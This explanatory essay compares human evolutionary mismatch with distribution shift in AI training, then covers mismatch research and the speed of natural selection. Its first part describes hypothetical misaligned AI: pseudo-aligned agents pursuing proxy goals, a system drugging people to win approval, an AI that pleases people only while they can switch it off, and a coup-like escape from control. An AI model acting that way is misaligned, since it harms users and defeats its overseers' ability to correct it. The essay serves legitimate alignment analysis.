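# Environmental change in human evolution compared with distribution shift in AI deployment

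## The comparison between human evolution and AI training

Sucralose is an artificial sweetener that tastes like sugar but supplies no energy. Humans like sweet things because, for most of the species' past, sweet foods contained calories, and people who sought out calories were more likely to survive and have children. Their descendants inherited a liking for the taste itself, and bought it when chemists produced it without the calories. Some AI researchers cite this case, along with junk food and contraception, as a warning. Evolution favoured reproduction but produced humans who want sweetness, and the difference mattered little until their circumstances changed. AI training favours whatever gets good results, so an AI may also end up wanting something other than what its developers rewarded, and nobody may notice until it is deployed in circumstances its training did not cover. Critics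 answer that developers can prepare an AI for new circumstances, which evolution could not do for humans.

### Selection, training and the drives they produce

In natural selection, heritable traits that help organisms reproduce become more common over generations. Biologists use the term inclusive genetic fitness for how well an organism passes on its genes, both directly and through relatives. An aunt who helps raise her nieces, for example, adds to her own fitness. An animal doesn't need to understand any of this. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives the example of squirrels. Those with a slight urge to hide nuts survived more winters than those without it, so the urge spread, even though a squirrel probably doesn't know that the nuts will feed it later.

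Such an urge is a proxy drive, a desire that favoured reproduction in the past without aiming at it. The human taste for sweetness is another. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that selection produced this taste rather than a desire for nutrition itself because linking taste buds to an existing reward system took only a fairly simple genetic change. A desire for nutrition would have required a brain that could grasp the concept, and human ancestors had to eat long before they had such a brain.

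A large language model begins as billions of random numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data. For example, it learns which ingredients tend to follow the opening of a recipe. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves as an assistant or agent, for instance by reinforcing the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. Both stages typically use gradient descent, a procedure that works out how a small change in each weight would affect the model's score on the training task and adjusts the weights accordingly. Developers choose what to score, but they do not write the inner workings that training produces and mostly cannot read them.

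Deployment is the use of a trained system on real tasks, such as answering a customer or editing a company's code. A system's training distribution is the range of situations it encountered in training and how often each occurred. A distribution shift is any difference between those situations and the ones the system encounters later, as when a driving system trained on dry roads first encounters snow. In the comparison with humans, the ancestral environment (the past conditions under which selection shaped a given trait) corresponds to the training distribution, and modern life corresponds to deployment.

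### From illustration to warning

AI safety researchers had already taken the term "optimization daemons" from discussions of humans and evolution when Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, proposed a more careful vocabulary for learning procedures that produce systems which themselves search for ways to reach a goal. They called the procedure the base optimizer and the system a mesa-optimizer, and pointed out that the two can have different objectives. In their evolutionary example, natural selection is the base optimizer, fitness is its objective, and human brains are the mesa-optimizers. A decision not to have children can serve a person's own objectives well even though it lowers their fitness.

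Their example from machine learning is simpler. An agent learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. Its reward is

O_base = 1 if it reaches a door, 0 otherwise.

In those mazes this is equivalent to

O_alt = 1 if it reaches something red, 0 otherwise.

In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to a door, or it might go to a red object, navigating as skilfully as before. Training did not determine which it would do, because seeking doors and seeking red objects earned the same reward there. Hubinger and colleagues call an agent that seeks red objects pseudo-aligned, meaning that its objective agrees with the intended one on past training data but differs elsewhere.

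The paper relies little on evolution. In a footnote, it describes the comparison as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but concedes that the comparison would not "live up to intense scrutiny." The detailed argument in the rest of the paper is about machine learning.

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relied on evolution much more heavily in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Item 16 concerns the loss function, the formula that scores a model during training. He argues that even hard training on an exact loss function does not create an internal goal of satisfying that function that persists when the system's surroundings change. His evidence is that selection shaped humans for fitness, yet humans do not explicitly pursue it. He calls this the only known case of such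 an outer process producing a general intelligence.

In item 15, Yudkowsky argues that human behaviour did not separate from reproductive fitness immediately after farming arrived, some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human capability. On his account, the separation came later, when contraception and many other technologies appeared in a burst that was very fast by the standards of natural selection, and many of the conditions that had kept human drives in line with reproduction failed together. He expects AI to follow the same course, with a sharp gain in capability followed by many failures at roughly the same time.

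Chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "You Don't Get What You Train For", turned the argument into a story for general readers. As *IABIED Book Review* retells it, two aliens try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. One reasons that selection rewards only the spread of genes, so humans will care only about that, and will eat only nourishing food and have sex only to produce offspring. The other correctly predicts that humans will have a jumble of drives that go along with reproduction, and will keep valuing them for their own sake even after learning where they came from.

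The chapter then imagines Mink, a chatbot whose makers train it to "delight and retain users". Yudkowsky and Soares ask what the zero-calorie version of a delighted user would be. They suggest that a powerful Mink might most like a conversation made of strings that look like gibberish to a human. No user typed such strings in training, so training never discouraged a taste for them, just as ancestral diets never discouraged a taste for sucralose.

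(Whether humans really fail by evolution's standard is itself in dispute: *Evolution Solved Alignment* treats the enormous number of living humans as a success, while Yudkowsky and Soares, in *A lot of people want kids*, point to falling birth rates and to sperm banks that have to pay their donors.)

### A weak claim and a strong claim

People draw two very different conclusions from this. The weak claim is that good behaviour on the training distribution does not guarantee good behaviour off it. The red doors show this in theory, and *IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment that shows it in practice. Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it had to collect a coin, and always put the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran to the end and rarely picked the coin up. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay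 hostile to the argument from evolution, accepts the weak claim. It objects that people want to go much further, when evolution supports nothing much stronger.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the strong claim that an advanced AI will by default behave catastrophically differently from what its developers intended once it leaves its training conditions. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes their most emphatic sentences, including their description of a mature AI's preferences as "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Hanson objects that the same reasoning would imply that human descendants will turn out worthless and murderous, since they will also change through culture and selection in ways that nobody can predict.

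These claims are far apart, and defenders of the book say that evolution was never meant to connect them on its own. According to *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the human case illustrates that the link between what a process trains for and what a mind wants once it has become much smarter is by default complex and contingent. The reply then argues, without relying on evolution, that training for success tends to produce minds with many internal drives whose combined effect during training is success. It adds that present-day models already show odd and conflicting drives, and that developers' repairs tend to hide these drives without removing them, so a model that behaves well after careful correction may misbehave when a user switches to Portuguese.

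That version still depends on distribution shift, though not on how closely gradient descent resembles natural selection. If the drives balance out in training, something about the AI or its situation has to change before they stop balancing out.

### The critics' answer

Critics reply that the human case went wrong for reasons that do not apply to AI or that developers can remove. Individual critics stress different parts of this argument, and the version below combines them.

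1. The modern environment is radically new. Supermarkets, contraceptives and calorie-free sweeteners have no counterpart in the conditions that shaped human drives.
2. Selection could not respond in time. It works through differences in reproduction from one generation to the next, and the changes came too fast for it.
3. Developers choose the training distribution and can make it diverse. They can include the situations they expect a system to meet, as well as unlikely ones that they fear.
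4. Developers can retrain a system after deployment. If it misbehaves in use, they can correct it and release a new version.
5. The human case is therefore weak evidence about AI.

Yudkowsky accepts something close to the first two premises, since his item 15 describes a burst of new technology that outpaced selection. He and his critics disagree about what follows from them. Critics infer that human drives stopped promoting fitness because the world moved outside the range that had shaped them and nothing corrected them. In AI, diverse training data widens that range in advance, and retraining supplies the correction. CoinRun shows the effect of diverse data on a small scale. Training an agent on levels with the coin in random places encourages it to go to the coin, because running to the end no longer reliably brings a reward.

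Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, contrasts AI training with evolution, which had no engineer who could pause it, check its progress, devise clever test cases and make changes. The philosopher William MacAskill lists similar advantages in his own review of the book. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares AI training to dog breeding instead of natural evolution. Breeders decide what conditions their dogs live in and which dogs reproduce, much as developers choose the pretraining text and the post-training tasks and rewards. Many modern breeds rarely attack people unprompted, which the essay describes as somewhat reassuring, though it adds that a superintelligent dog might prefer a world of ideal owners to one of actual humans. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, reaches the fifth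 premise through a different argument, in which modern humans are a fresh training run rather than an old system in a new setting.

Some critics object to comparing the mechanisms of evolution and AI training, as well as their environments. Selection can only alter a genome, which builds a brain that then does its own learning, whereas gradient descent adjusts the network directly. Critics quoted in *IABIED Book Review* conclude that developers have much finer control over motives than evolution had. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but draw a more pessimistic conclusion. They argue that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, so selection had to favour simple solutions, and one simple way to make an animal seem like a good friend is to make it one. A network trained by gradient descent can store huge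 numbers of conversational patterns, so training depends less on real friendliness to produce the appearance of it.

### The main reply

Defenders of the comparison do not deny that developers have tools that evolution lacked, and *A reply to MacAskill* states this explicitly. They mainly reply that advanced AI will encounter or create situations as new to it as modernity was to humans, and that the tools will not cover those situations.

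In items 10 to 12 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that some such situations are inevitable. Developers cannot train a dangerous system by letting it do lethal things and then penalizing it. They have to train it where mistakes are survivable and hope that the good behaviour carries over to situations where they are not. He also argues that a rise in intelligence is itself a distribution shift, because a more capable system has options that a weaker one never had to turn down. This challenges premise 3. It equally challenges premise 4, since retraining after a failure requires someone who is still able to do it.

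The AI would create other new situations itself, as humans did when they went from living on the savannah to building supermarkets, which they stocked according to the drives they had. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes an AI equivalent in which a system that learned to win expressions of approval gains more power over its surroundings than it had in training, and discovers that drugging people makes them express happiness. Diverse training data might prevent that particular discovery if someone had thought of it beforehand.

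Yudkowsky expects competence to survive such changes better than good motives do. He argues in item 21 that false beliefs get corrected when predictions based on them fail, but nothing comparable corrects a preference that agreed with the training signal in every case tested. *Sharp left turn discourse* describes a similar worry among pessimists that an AI may be truly motivated to obey, but in a way that does not survive "wrenching distribution shifts" as it repeatedly changes its own ideas.

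How serious this problem is depends partly on whether AI systems pass abruptly from safe to dangerous. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect a sharp break between systems weak enough to study and the first systems that cannot be recalled. If there is no such break, developers could keep using each generation to help align the next. *A reply to MacAskill* responds with the example of a general who receives one new soldier a day. His army never grows suddenly, but at some point he becomes able to stage a coup, and tests from before that point are an unreliable guide to what he will do after it.

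## How new the modern human environment is

The critics' first premise is that the modern environment is radically new. Research on evolutionary mismatch by biologists, psychologists and anthropologists shows that some parts of human life have changed enormously within two centuries, while others have hardly changed.

### What counts as a mismatch

Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, define a mismatch as harm that arises when a trait evolved in one environment and the organism now lives in another. To identify a mismatch, a researcher has to specify the trait (T), the environment in which it evolved (E1) and the new environment (E2), and show that T does harm in E2 that it did not do in E1. For short-sightedness, T is how a child's eye develops in response to what the child looks at. E1 is outdoor life, with things to look at near and far,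 and E2 is a childhood spent largely indoors, looking at things close by.

Li, van Vugt and Colarelli (2018), in *The evolutionary mismatch hypothesis*, define mismatch differently, as the lag that results when an environment changes faster than an evolved mechanism can adapt to it. They require T to be an adaptation, meaning a trait that selection kept because it solved a problem of survival or reproduction, whereas Lloyd and colleagues also include traits that were once neutral or even harmful. But Li and colleagues don't require mismatch to be harmful. Their examples include internet dating, which gives some people access to better partners than their ancestors could have met.

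They also distinguish changes in a mechanism's input from changes in what its output leads to. Replacing fruit with sweets changes the input. With contraception, the desire and the act can stay the same, but the act no longer leads to a baby.

Reproductive success and well-being can also diverge. Li and colleagues class birth control as lowering fitness while giving people what they want. Lloyd and colleagues count harm to either as a mismatch, but Bourrat and Griffiths reply in *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine* that formal work in that field consistently uses fitness. Fitness is the relevant standard for the comparison with AI because selection favoured only reproduction. Short-sightedness makes life worse, but probably few people have fewer children because of it, so it is a poor example of an organism departing from what selection favoured. Birth control is a much better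 example, even though its users are glad to have it.

### The ancestral environment

In the late 1960s, the British psychologist John Bowlby called the environment in which humans evolved the "environment of evolutionary adaptedness", and argued that no civilised society today conforms to it. People have often taken the term to mean a single place and period. For example, Elton, in *Environments, Adaptation and Evolutionary Medicine*, mentions a British television programme that sent people to the Kalahari for a "Stone Age Fat Camp" with the !Kung, a foraging people of southern Africa.

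The technical meaning is more abstract. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, whom Elton quotes, call it a "statistical composite of environments" that differs from one adaptation to another. Bourrat and Griffiths describe it as a set of values in a model of natural selection. Each value is a weighted sum of the conditions organisms experienced over the period relevant to explaining the trait. For a population that spent most of its history in cold valleys and some of it on warm plains, the ancestral temperature is an average and a range rather than a single value.

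The same surroundings can be new for one trait and old for another. People who grow up together from infancy tend not to find each other attractive as adults, which in the past discouraged siblings from mating. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups, so this tendency kept suitable partners apart. The kibbutz was a new environment for that tendency, even though the food, the climate and the parents' affection could all have been ordinary.

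Critics object that the past was varied and that nobody knows it well. Elton points out that early human relatives lived in woodland, grassland and tropical forest, and had reached Georgia in the Caucasus by 1.8 million years ago. Some climate changes during the ice ages took only a few decades. She also warns against treating modern foragers as survivors of the Stone Age, since their ways of life have developed alongside farming. The Hill Kharia of northern Bengal, for example, have switched between farming and foraging, partly under pressure from outsiders.

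In 1998, the anthropologist William Irons proposed a narrower term, the adaptively relevant environment, which covers only the features that a particular adaptation needs in order to work. A researcher studying whether modern life suits the human eye can therefore focus on the distances at which ancestral children focused their eyes and ignore most other features of the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 10,000 years ago.

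The philosopher David Buller, in *Evolutionary Psychology*, argues against the slogan that modern skulls house a Stone Age mind. He argues that genes build an excess of connections in the brain and experience then prunes them, so an adult's specialised brain structures reflect the surroundings in which that person grew up. He also argues that farming and industry transformed human surroundings so thoroughly that the change must have created strong pressure for further psychological evolution.

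A varied past and a flexible brain make the modern environment less foreign to humans, but only partly. Lloyd and colleagues argue that flexible traits are as vulnerable to mismatch as fixed ones, because selection adjusted their flexibility to a particular pattern of variation. Tanning protects skin well when sunlight strengthens over a season, but poorly when an office worker goes straight to the beach. During the Second World War, a German blockade caused a seven-month famine in the Netherlands, and people who were in the womb at the time later had unusually high rates of diet-related disease. Their bodies had probably prepared for lifelong scarcity, because in the past food before birth was a good guide to food afterwards. Their ancestors had experienced both hunger and plenty, but seldom in such quick succession. An AI trained on diverse situations could have a similar problem if deployment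 combines those situations in a new way.

### What changed

Humans lived by hunting and gathering until some of them began to farm, roughly 10,000 years ago. Farming changed what they ate, but for a long time the only sweet foods available to most people were fruit and honey. The average Briton consumed about 4 pounds of sugar a year in 1700 and about 90 by the early twentieth century. Lloyd and colleagues illustrate the effect of modern diets as a whole by comparing Westerners with people on the Trobriand Islands of Melanesia, whose diet is largely pre-agricultural. Nearly everyone on a Western diet has some fatty deposits in their blood vessels, and the Westerners with the least resemble the islanders with the most.

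Physical activity fell later, as machines, cars and desk jobs spread in the twentieth century. Hadza foragers in Tanzania spend a little over two hours a day in moderate or vigorous activity. Health authorities recommend about that much per week, and nearly a third of the world's adults did less in 2022.

Farming increased infectious disease, and sanitation, vaccines and antibiotics later reversed much of that increase. Measles, for example, dies out in isolated populations smaller than a few hundred thousand, so it could become permanent only after farming made large, connected populations possible. In the United States, infections killed about 800 people per 100,000 in 1900 and fewer than 40 in 1980. Bourrat and Griffiths regard the near-elimination of gut worms in rich countries as one of the clearest cases of a new environment, because worms had been a more or less constant part of human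 life and records show when they disappeared. Li and colleagues add that very clean homes may deprive infants' immune systems of bacteria they need to develop properly, and report links with asthma and allergies.

According to Buller, people in the Pleistocene lived in groups of 50 to 150, and groups grew steadily larger after farming began. Li and colleagues put modern population densities at up to 100,000 times those of ancestral environments. Electronic media also expose people to strangers they never meet. In experiments that Li and colleagues cite, briefly viewing ten photographs of attractive women made men less committed to their long-term partners.

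Roughly half of all children died before adulthood in both foraging and farming societies. The rate began to fall decisively only in the nineteenth century, and fewer than one child in twenty now dies before the age of fifteen.

Some forms of contraception are very old, since withdrawal and long breastfeeding need no equipment. Rubber condoms date from the mid-nineteenth century, and American regulators approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960. Nearly two thirds of married women of childbearing age worldwide now use some form of contraception.

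Most of these changes are far more recent than farming. Two centuries is about eight human generations, which is very little time for genetic change.

### What stayed the same

Cofnas (2016) applies the terms "evolutionarily novel" and "evolutionarily familiar" to individual elements of an environment, and much of modern life is familiar. Babies still need years of care. People still do better with friends, and still compete for status in ways that affect whom they marry and what they can give their children. Falls, fire and deep water are as dangerous as ever. The drives that deal with these things mostly still work as they did before. For example, a parent's attachment to a child helps keep the child alive in a tower block as it did in a forager camp.

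Sometimes an old drive still helps a person's genes, but people no longer approve of the result. Li and colleagues give the example of managers who favour relatives over better-qualified applicants. This helps the managers' genes, as it presumably always did, but companies write rules against it. Other old preferences survive although the reason for them has gone. People still tend to choose tall, strong men as leaders, which made sense when leading meant hunting and fighting.

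### Why people have fewer children

Fertility is the hardest case to interpret, because it bears directly on fitness and because researchers disagree about why it has fallen. It is usually measured by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. This averages about five or six in the foraging societies anthropologists have studied and about six or seven in traditional farming societies, with wide variation in both. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the world rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* (2024) notes that more than half of all countries and areas are below 2.1, roughly the rate a population with low child mortality needs to replace itself. According to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* (2026), the economists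 Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded in August 2026 that humanity had probably fallen below replacement that year for the first time.

American women had about seven children each in 1800 and little more than two by the mid-1930s, about 25 years before the pill went on sale. Couples limited births through withdrawal, abstinence, condoms and abortion. This counts against the simple story that new technology separated sex from having children. Couples who practised withdrawal for years must have wanted smaller families, or at least thought they could not afford larger ones.

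Some researchers attribute that wish to evolutionary mismatch. Li and colleagues suggest that dense populations trigger mechanisms that evolved to delay reproduction when competition for resources was intense. Historical records and experiments link density with later and slower reproduction, but density can hardly be the whole cause, since American fertility fell throughout the nineteenth century, when the country was thinly settled. In *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026) put more weight on social competition, which they think modern conditions intensify.

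Cultural explanations of falling birth rates start from the fact that people copy one another. In nineteenth-century Europe, neighbouring districts with similar economies but different languages sometimes began to limit births decades apart, which is hard to explain as a biological response to living conditions.

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (Kaj Sotala, 2023) gives a third explanation, drawing on the book *The Anthropology of Childhood*, which argues that family size has always depended on how much children need from their parents and how much they contribute. Foragers have fewer children because each is a burden into its teens, while farmers have more because their children work. Modern children spend their youth in school and contribute almost nothing to the household, so one would expect parents to have few children and invest heavily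 in each.

Having fewer children and investing more in each could in principle increase fitness, if a few well-provided children produced more grandchildren than many poor ones would. But in Sweden, people born between 1915 and 1929 who had small families left better-educated and richer descendants, but fewer of them. If this holds elsewhere, the investment explanation becomes a form of mismatch, in which parents still respond to the demands of raising children as their ancestors did, but the response no longer leaves them with more descendants. Culture may then determine how quickly each population shifts to small families.

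### Old drives in new proportions

Sotala uses the history of family size to argue that humans have changed much less than the evolutionary warning implies. He first objects to the idea that evolution optimised humans for fitness. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths lets the paler ones breed more often. In Sotala's worked example, each copy of the pale-wing gene variant leaves 45 copies in the next generation, and each copy of the dark variant leaves 32.5. These numbers are the variants' fitness, and they only measure how strongly the breeder favoured the pale moths he wanted. Natural selection likewise favoured particular traits at particular times, so Sotala thinks the fair test is whether humans still have the drives that selection gave them.

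Sotala argues that humans have always weighed children against their other desires, and that modern culture has only changed the balance. Sexual desire was never enough for reproduction, because a baby that nobody looks after dies. Selection also had to produce a wish for children and an urge to protect them, and both are still common. In a 2022 survey, 78% of respondents had or wanted children. Putting other things first is not new either. One team of anthropologists found that 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo foragers of Bolivia ended in infanticide. Sotala also cites Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning people to forager-like habits.

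Forager women had more than twice as many births as women do today, but many of the children died. Because the human population grew extremely slowly for most of its history, the average woman must have had only slightly more than two children who survived to become parents. Modern families are close to that number. Hunger, disease and the labour of carrying small children kept foragers from raising more, whereas many people today stop there even though they have enough food and medicine to raise more.

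One commenter on Sotala's essay replies that infanticide is no substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and takes a great deal of the mother's energy. The commenter also points out that a man could father hundreds of children through sperm banks with almost no effort, yet hardly any men try. Sotala answers that ancestral environments contained no sperm banks, so selection never produced a desire to use them. This explains the behaviour, but Sotala thereby concedes much of the commenter's point that people pass up such opportunities when they are new.

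Another commenter agrees that human drives are old but finds little reassurance in this. Some drives, such as those to breathe or blink, specify a behaviour. Others, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, leave people to work out what to do, so the same drive can lead to new actions when the facts change. For nearly all of history nobody could set out to eradicate a disease, but once people had vaccines and understood how infection spreads, they eradicated smallpox without needing any new desire. The commenter imagines an AI that makes people happy only because they would otherwise switch it off. Once people can no longer switch it off, its behaviour becomes lethal even though its goal has not changed.

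Sotala accepts the weak claim about behaviour outside training, but denies that human history supports the strong claim of catastrophe. He argues that people thousands of years ago would have understood the smallpox campaign and might have celebrated the doctors as heroes. He also argues that if an AI extended its drives to new circumstances as humans have, its makers would generally be happy with the result.

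This argument is persuasive for an AI that has acquired the drives its makers wanted. Ancient people would have approved of the smallpox campaign because they hated disease for the same reasons modern people do. The commenter's AI never cared about human happiness for its own sake, so the persistence of its drives wouldn't protect anyone. The age of human drives doesn't show whether training will produce an AI with the intended drives, because that depends on how machine learning works.

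### Where "radically new" is accurate

Manufactured food, high population density, freedom from parasites, the survival of most children and the ease of separating sex from reproduction are new features of the human environment. The needs of infants, the value of friends and status, and the dangers of injury are not new. Changes of habitat and climate are not new in kind either.

Novelty was not always bad for reproduction, either. The fall in child mortality helped the human population grow from about one billion in 1800 to more than eight billion today, even as births per woman declined. So the critics' first premise is true of some important parts of life but not others, and the overall amount of change is a poor predictor of its consequences. In the kibbutzim, changing one feature of childhood was enough to make a useful aversion apply to suitable partners. An AI's deployment could likewise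 resemble its training in almost every respect but differ in the one its good behaviour depended on.

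## How fast natural selection can respond

The critics' second premise is that selection could not respond to the modern environment in time. Geneticists can estimate how fast selection acts because its speed depends mainly on how strongly a trait affects reproduction and how much of the trait's variation children inherit.

### The breeder's equation

Traits that vary by degree, such as height or body fat, usually depend on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Selection on such a trait shifts the mix of variants slightly in every generation. The standard formula for the resulting change is the breeder's equation:

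R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the trait's average in the parents' generation when each person is weighted by their number of children, minus the unweighted average. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences whose effects add up. The response, R, is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

Suppose a trait has a heritability of 0.3, and parents exceed the average of their generation by 0.1 standard deviations. Then the trait's average rises by R = 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 standard deviations per generation. If the trait varied as much as height does among adults of one sex, with a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, this would be about 2 millimetres. A rise of one standard deviation would take 33 generations, or nearly a thousand years at 29 years per generation.

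Selection can be stronger than that. Contraception may have strengthened selection for wanting children, because births depend more on that desire when sex no longer leads to them by default. Suppose that people averaged two children, and that each additional standard deviation in the desire for children added half a child. S would then be 0.25, and with the same heritability the average desire would rise by 0.075 standard deviations per generation. In the two to three generations since the pill was approved in 1960, it would have risen by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. A rise of one full standard deviation would take about four centuries.

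A haldane is a change of one standard deviation per generation. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, report that surveys of wild populations often find rates above 0.1 haldanes, though most rates are lower. These fast rates seem not to last, since rates measured over a few generations are higher than rates measured over many. Part of the change is not genetic, because the differences between populations shrink when researchers raise animals or plants from each in the same conditions.

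### How long a new variant takes to spread

The breeder's equation describes selection on variation that a population already has. If a useful variant first has to arise by mutation, it starts as a single copy and needs much longer to reach everyone. Geneticists say that a variant has reached fixation when it has replaced every alternative. The time this takes is approximately

t = (2/s) ln(2N) generations,

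where N is the number of breeding individuals and s, the selection coefficient, is the proportional gain in offspring from carrying one copy. With s = 0.1, carriers of one copy leave eleven surviving children for every ten that other people leave.

The formula follows from exponential growth. Each person has two copies of most genes, so a new variant begins as one copy among 2N. While the variant is rare, its number of copies grows by a fraction s per generation, so it takes about (1/s) ln(2N) generations to become common. The old variant then declines at the same rate, which takes the same time.

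For N = 10,000, ln(2N) is about 9.9, so fixation takes about 2,000 generations at s = 0.01 and about 200 at s = 0.1, or roughly 57,000 and 5,700 years. *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint* (Stephan, 2025) gives 198 generations for s = 0.1 and 20,000 chromosomes, which corresponds to 10,000 people with two copies each. Population size makes little difference because it appears inside the logarithm. Fixation would take only about twice as long in a population of a billion as in one of 10,000.

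The formula assumes a population of constant size, a constant advantage, and two copies that help twice as much as one. (Some geneticists define s as the advantage of two copies, which changes the 2 in front to a 4.) It also leaves out the variants that disappear by chance, which is what happens to most beneficial mutations, as Roberts and Josephs (2026) point out in *Summary statistics and approximate bayesian computation are comparable to convolutional neural networks*. Charlesworth (2019), in *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation*, shows that chance also makes the time to fixation vary considerably, even in very large populations. It matters surprisingly little whether one copy gives half the benefit of two or some other share.

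Even with these refinements, natural selection has had too little time to respond to the contraceptive pill. A new variant with a very large advantage of 10% would have increased, on average, from one copy to about 1.3 in three generations.

### Where selection did keep up

Over thousands of years, natural selection can make a rare genetic variant common. Most mammals stop producing lactase, the enzyme that digests the sugar in milk, after weaning, and most humans once did too. A variant that keeps the enzyme active in adults was very rare in Europe when people there began to keep dairy animals, but it became common within about 9,000 years. *Modeling the spatiotemporal spread of beneficial alleles using ancient genomes* traces that spread using DNA from skeletons.

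Many Tibetans have adapted to thin air through natural selection. People who move to high altitude produce extra red blood cells, which can thicken the blood dangerously. Many Tibetans carry a variant of the gene EPAS1 that limits this reaction, and their ancestors acquired it by interbreeding with Denisovans, an extinct group of humans. Other populations also gained useful variants through interbreeding, according to *Understanding rare and common diseases in the context of human evolution* (2016). Interbreeding can supply a variant without the wait for a new mutation, but only if a nearby population already carries it.

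The largest survey of this kind is by Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*. They analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 modern people. Migration can make a variant common without selection, when newcomers who carry it replace the earlier inhabitants. The researchers therefore compared every individual's DNA with everyone else's and tested whether the date at which people lived helped predict how common a variant was, beyond what their ancestry predicted.

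They found 479 places in the genome with a more than 99% probability of selection in a consistent direction, and estimate the true number at over 3,800, most under selection too weak to identify individually. Earlier searches of ancient DNA had found 12 in 2015 and 21 in 2024. Of 38 signals from previous studies, 20 failed the new test, mostly because those studies had not fully accounted for migration. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) extended the search beyond Europe and identified 31 signals in a smaller sample of 7,244 people from five world regions.

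Each of the hundreds of selected variants changed in frequency slowly. The median selection coefficient in West Eurasia, defined here as the advantage of having two copies, was 0.86%. By the equation Akbari and colleagues fitted, a variant with that coefficient would take nearly 15,000 years to go from 10% of all copies to 50%. If it had been at 10% in 1960, it would be at about 10.1% now.

Akbari and colleagues found that variants that raise body fat in people today became rarer, and the combined genetic score fell by about one standard deviation over ten thousand years. That is roughly 0.003 standard deviations per generation, a tenth of the rate in the worked example. They suggest that a tendency to store fat may have helped foragers survive shortages but become harmful after people took up farming. If so, selection has been responding to farming for most of farming's history, and the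 response was still incomplete when industrial food arrived. This interpretation is uncertain because the score is based on the variants' effects in industrial societies, and their effects in ancient people may have been different.

The direction of selection also changed over time. One variant of the gene TYK2 makes people who carry two copies highly susceptible to tuberculosis. Its frequency rose from almost zero to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%, perhaps because different diseases had become widespread. Such reversals help explain why human populations differ completely at only a handful of places in the genome, when they should differ completely at many if all these selection pressures had operated steadily for tens of thousands of years. Conditions evidently tend to change before a favoured variant can spread to everyone.

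Adapting to one environment can create a mismatch with a later one. *Ancient DNA reveals that natural selection has upregulated the immune system* (2026) links ten thousand years of selection on immune genes to the rise of infectious disease in that period. If asthma and allergies come partly from growing up in very clean surroundings, this adaptation to infection helped cause them.

### Selection in living populations

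Natural selection still acts on humans, and researchers can measure it by checking whether people with particular genetic variants have more children than others. Much of this work concerns education, because the available samples are unusually large and education affects when people start families.

Iceland has nearly complete family records for everyone born since 1910. Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, combined these records with genetic data on more than 100,000 Icelanders. They scored each person on 620,000 genetic markers, weighting each marker by how strongly it is associated with years of schooling in other countries. The score explains less than 4% of the variation in Icelanders' schooling, but it also predicts how many children people have. Women who scored one standard deviation above average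 had 0.084 fewer children, and those who became mothers did so about seven months later.

The delay seems to account for most of the difference. Women with high and low scores have equally many children when births at age 21 or younger are excluded. Time spent in school is only part of the reason, since the association persists among women with the same amount of education.

As a result, the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. This is about 0.03 per generation, as in the worked example. Kong and colleagues add that the full genetic contribution to schooling could be falling two or three times as fast, since their score captures only part of it. Even so, schooling itself was rising. Among Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953, selection was lowering the genetic component of schooling by about a month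 and a half per generation, far less than the increase in actual schooling.

*Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (2022) offers an economic explanation for this kind of selection. People who can earn more can afford more children, but they also give up more income for each hour they spend raising them. If the lost income matters more, variants that improve earning power will become rarer. A change in childcare or wages could weaken or reverse this selection, and its direction has changed before. In the data from West Eurasia, variants associated with more schooling today became more common over the past ten thousand years. Most of that increase happened more than 2,000 years ago, when almost nobody went to school, so selection must have been favouring something else.

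Culture can also move behaviour in the opposite direction to selection. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (2025) notes that selection strongly favours early motherhood, yet women in Europe and the United States began having children considerably later in the second half of the twentieth century. Selection was still acting on the genes that influence when women start families, but its effect was too small to see beside changes in education, work and custom.

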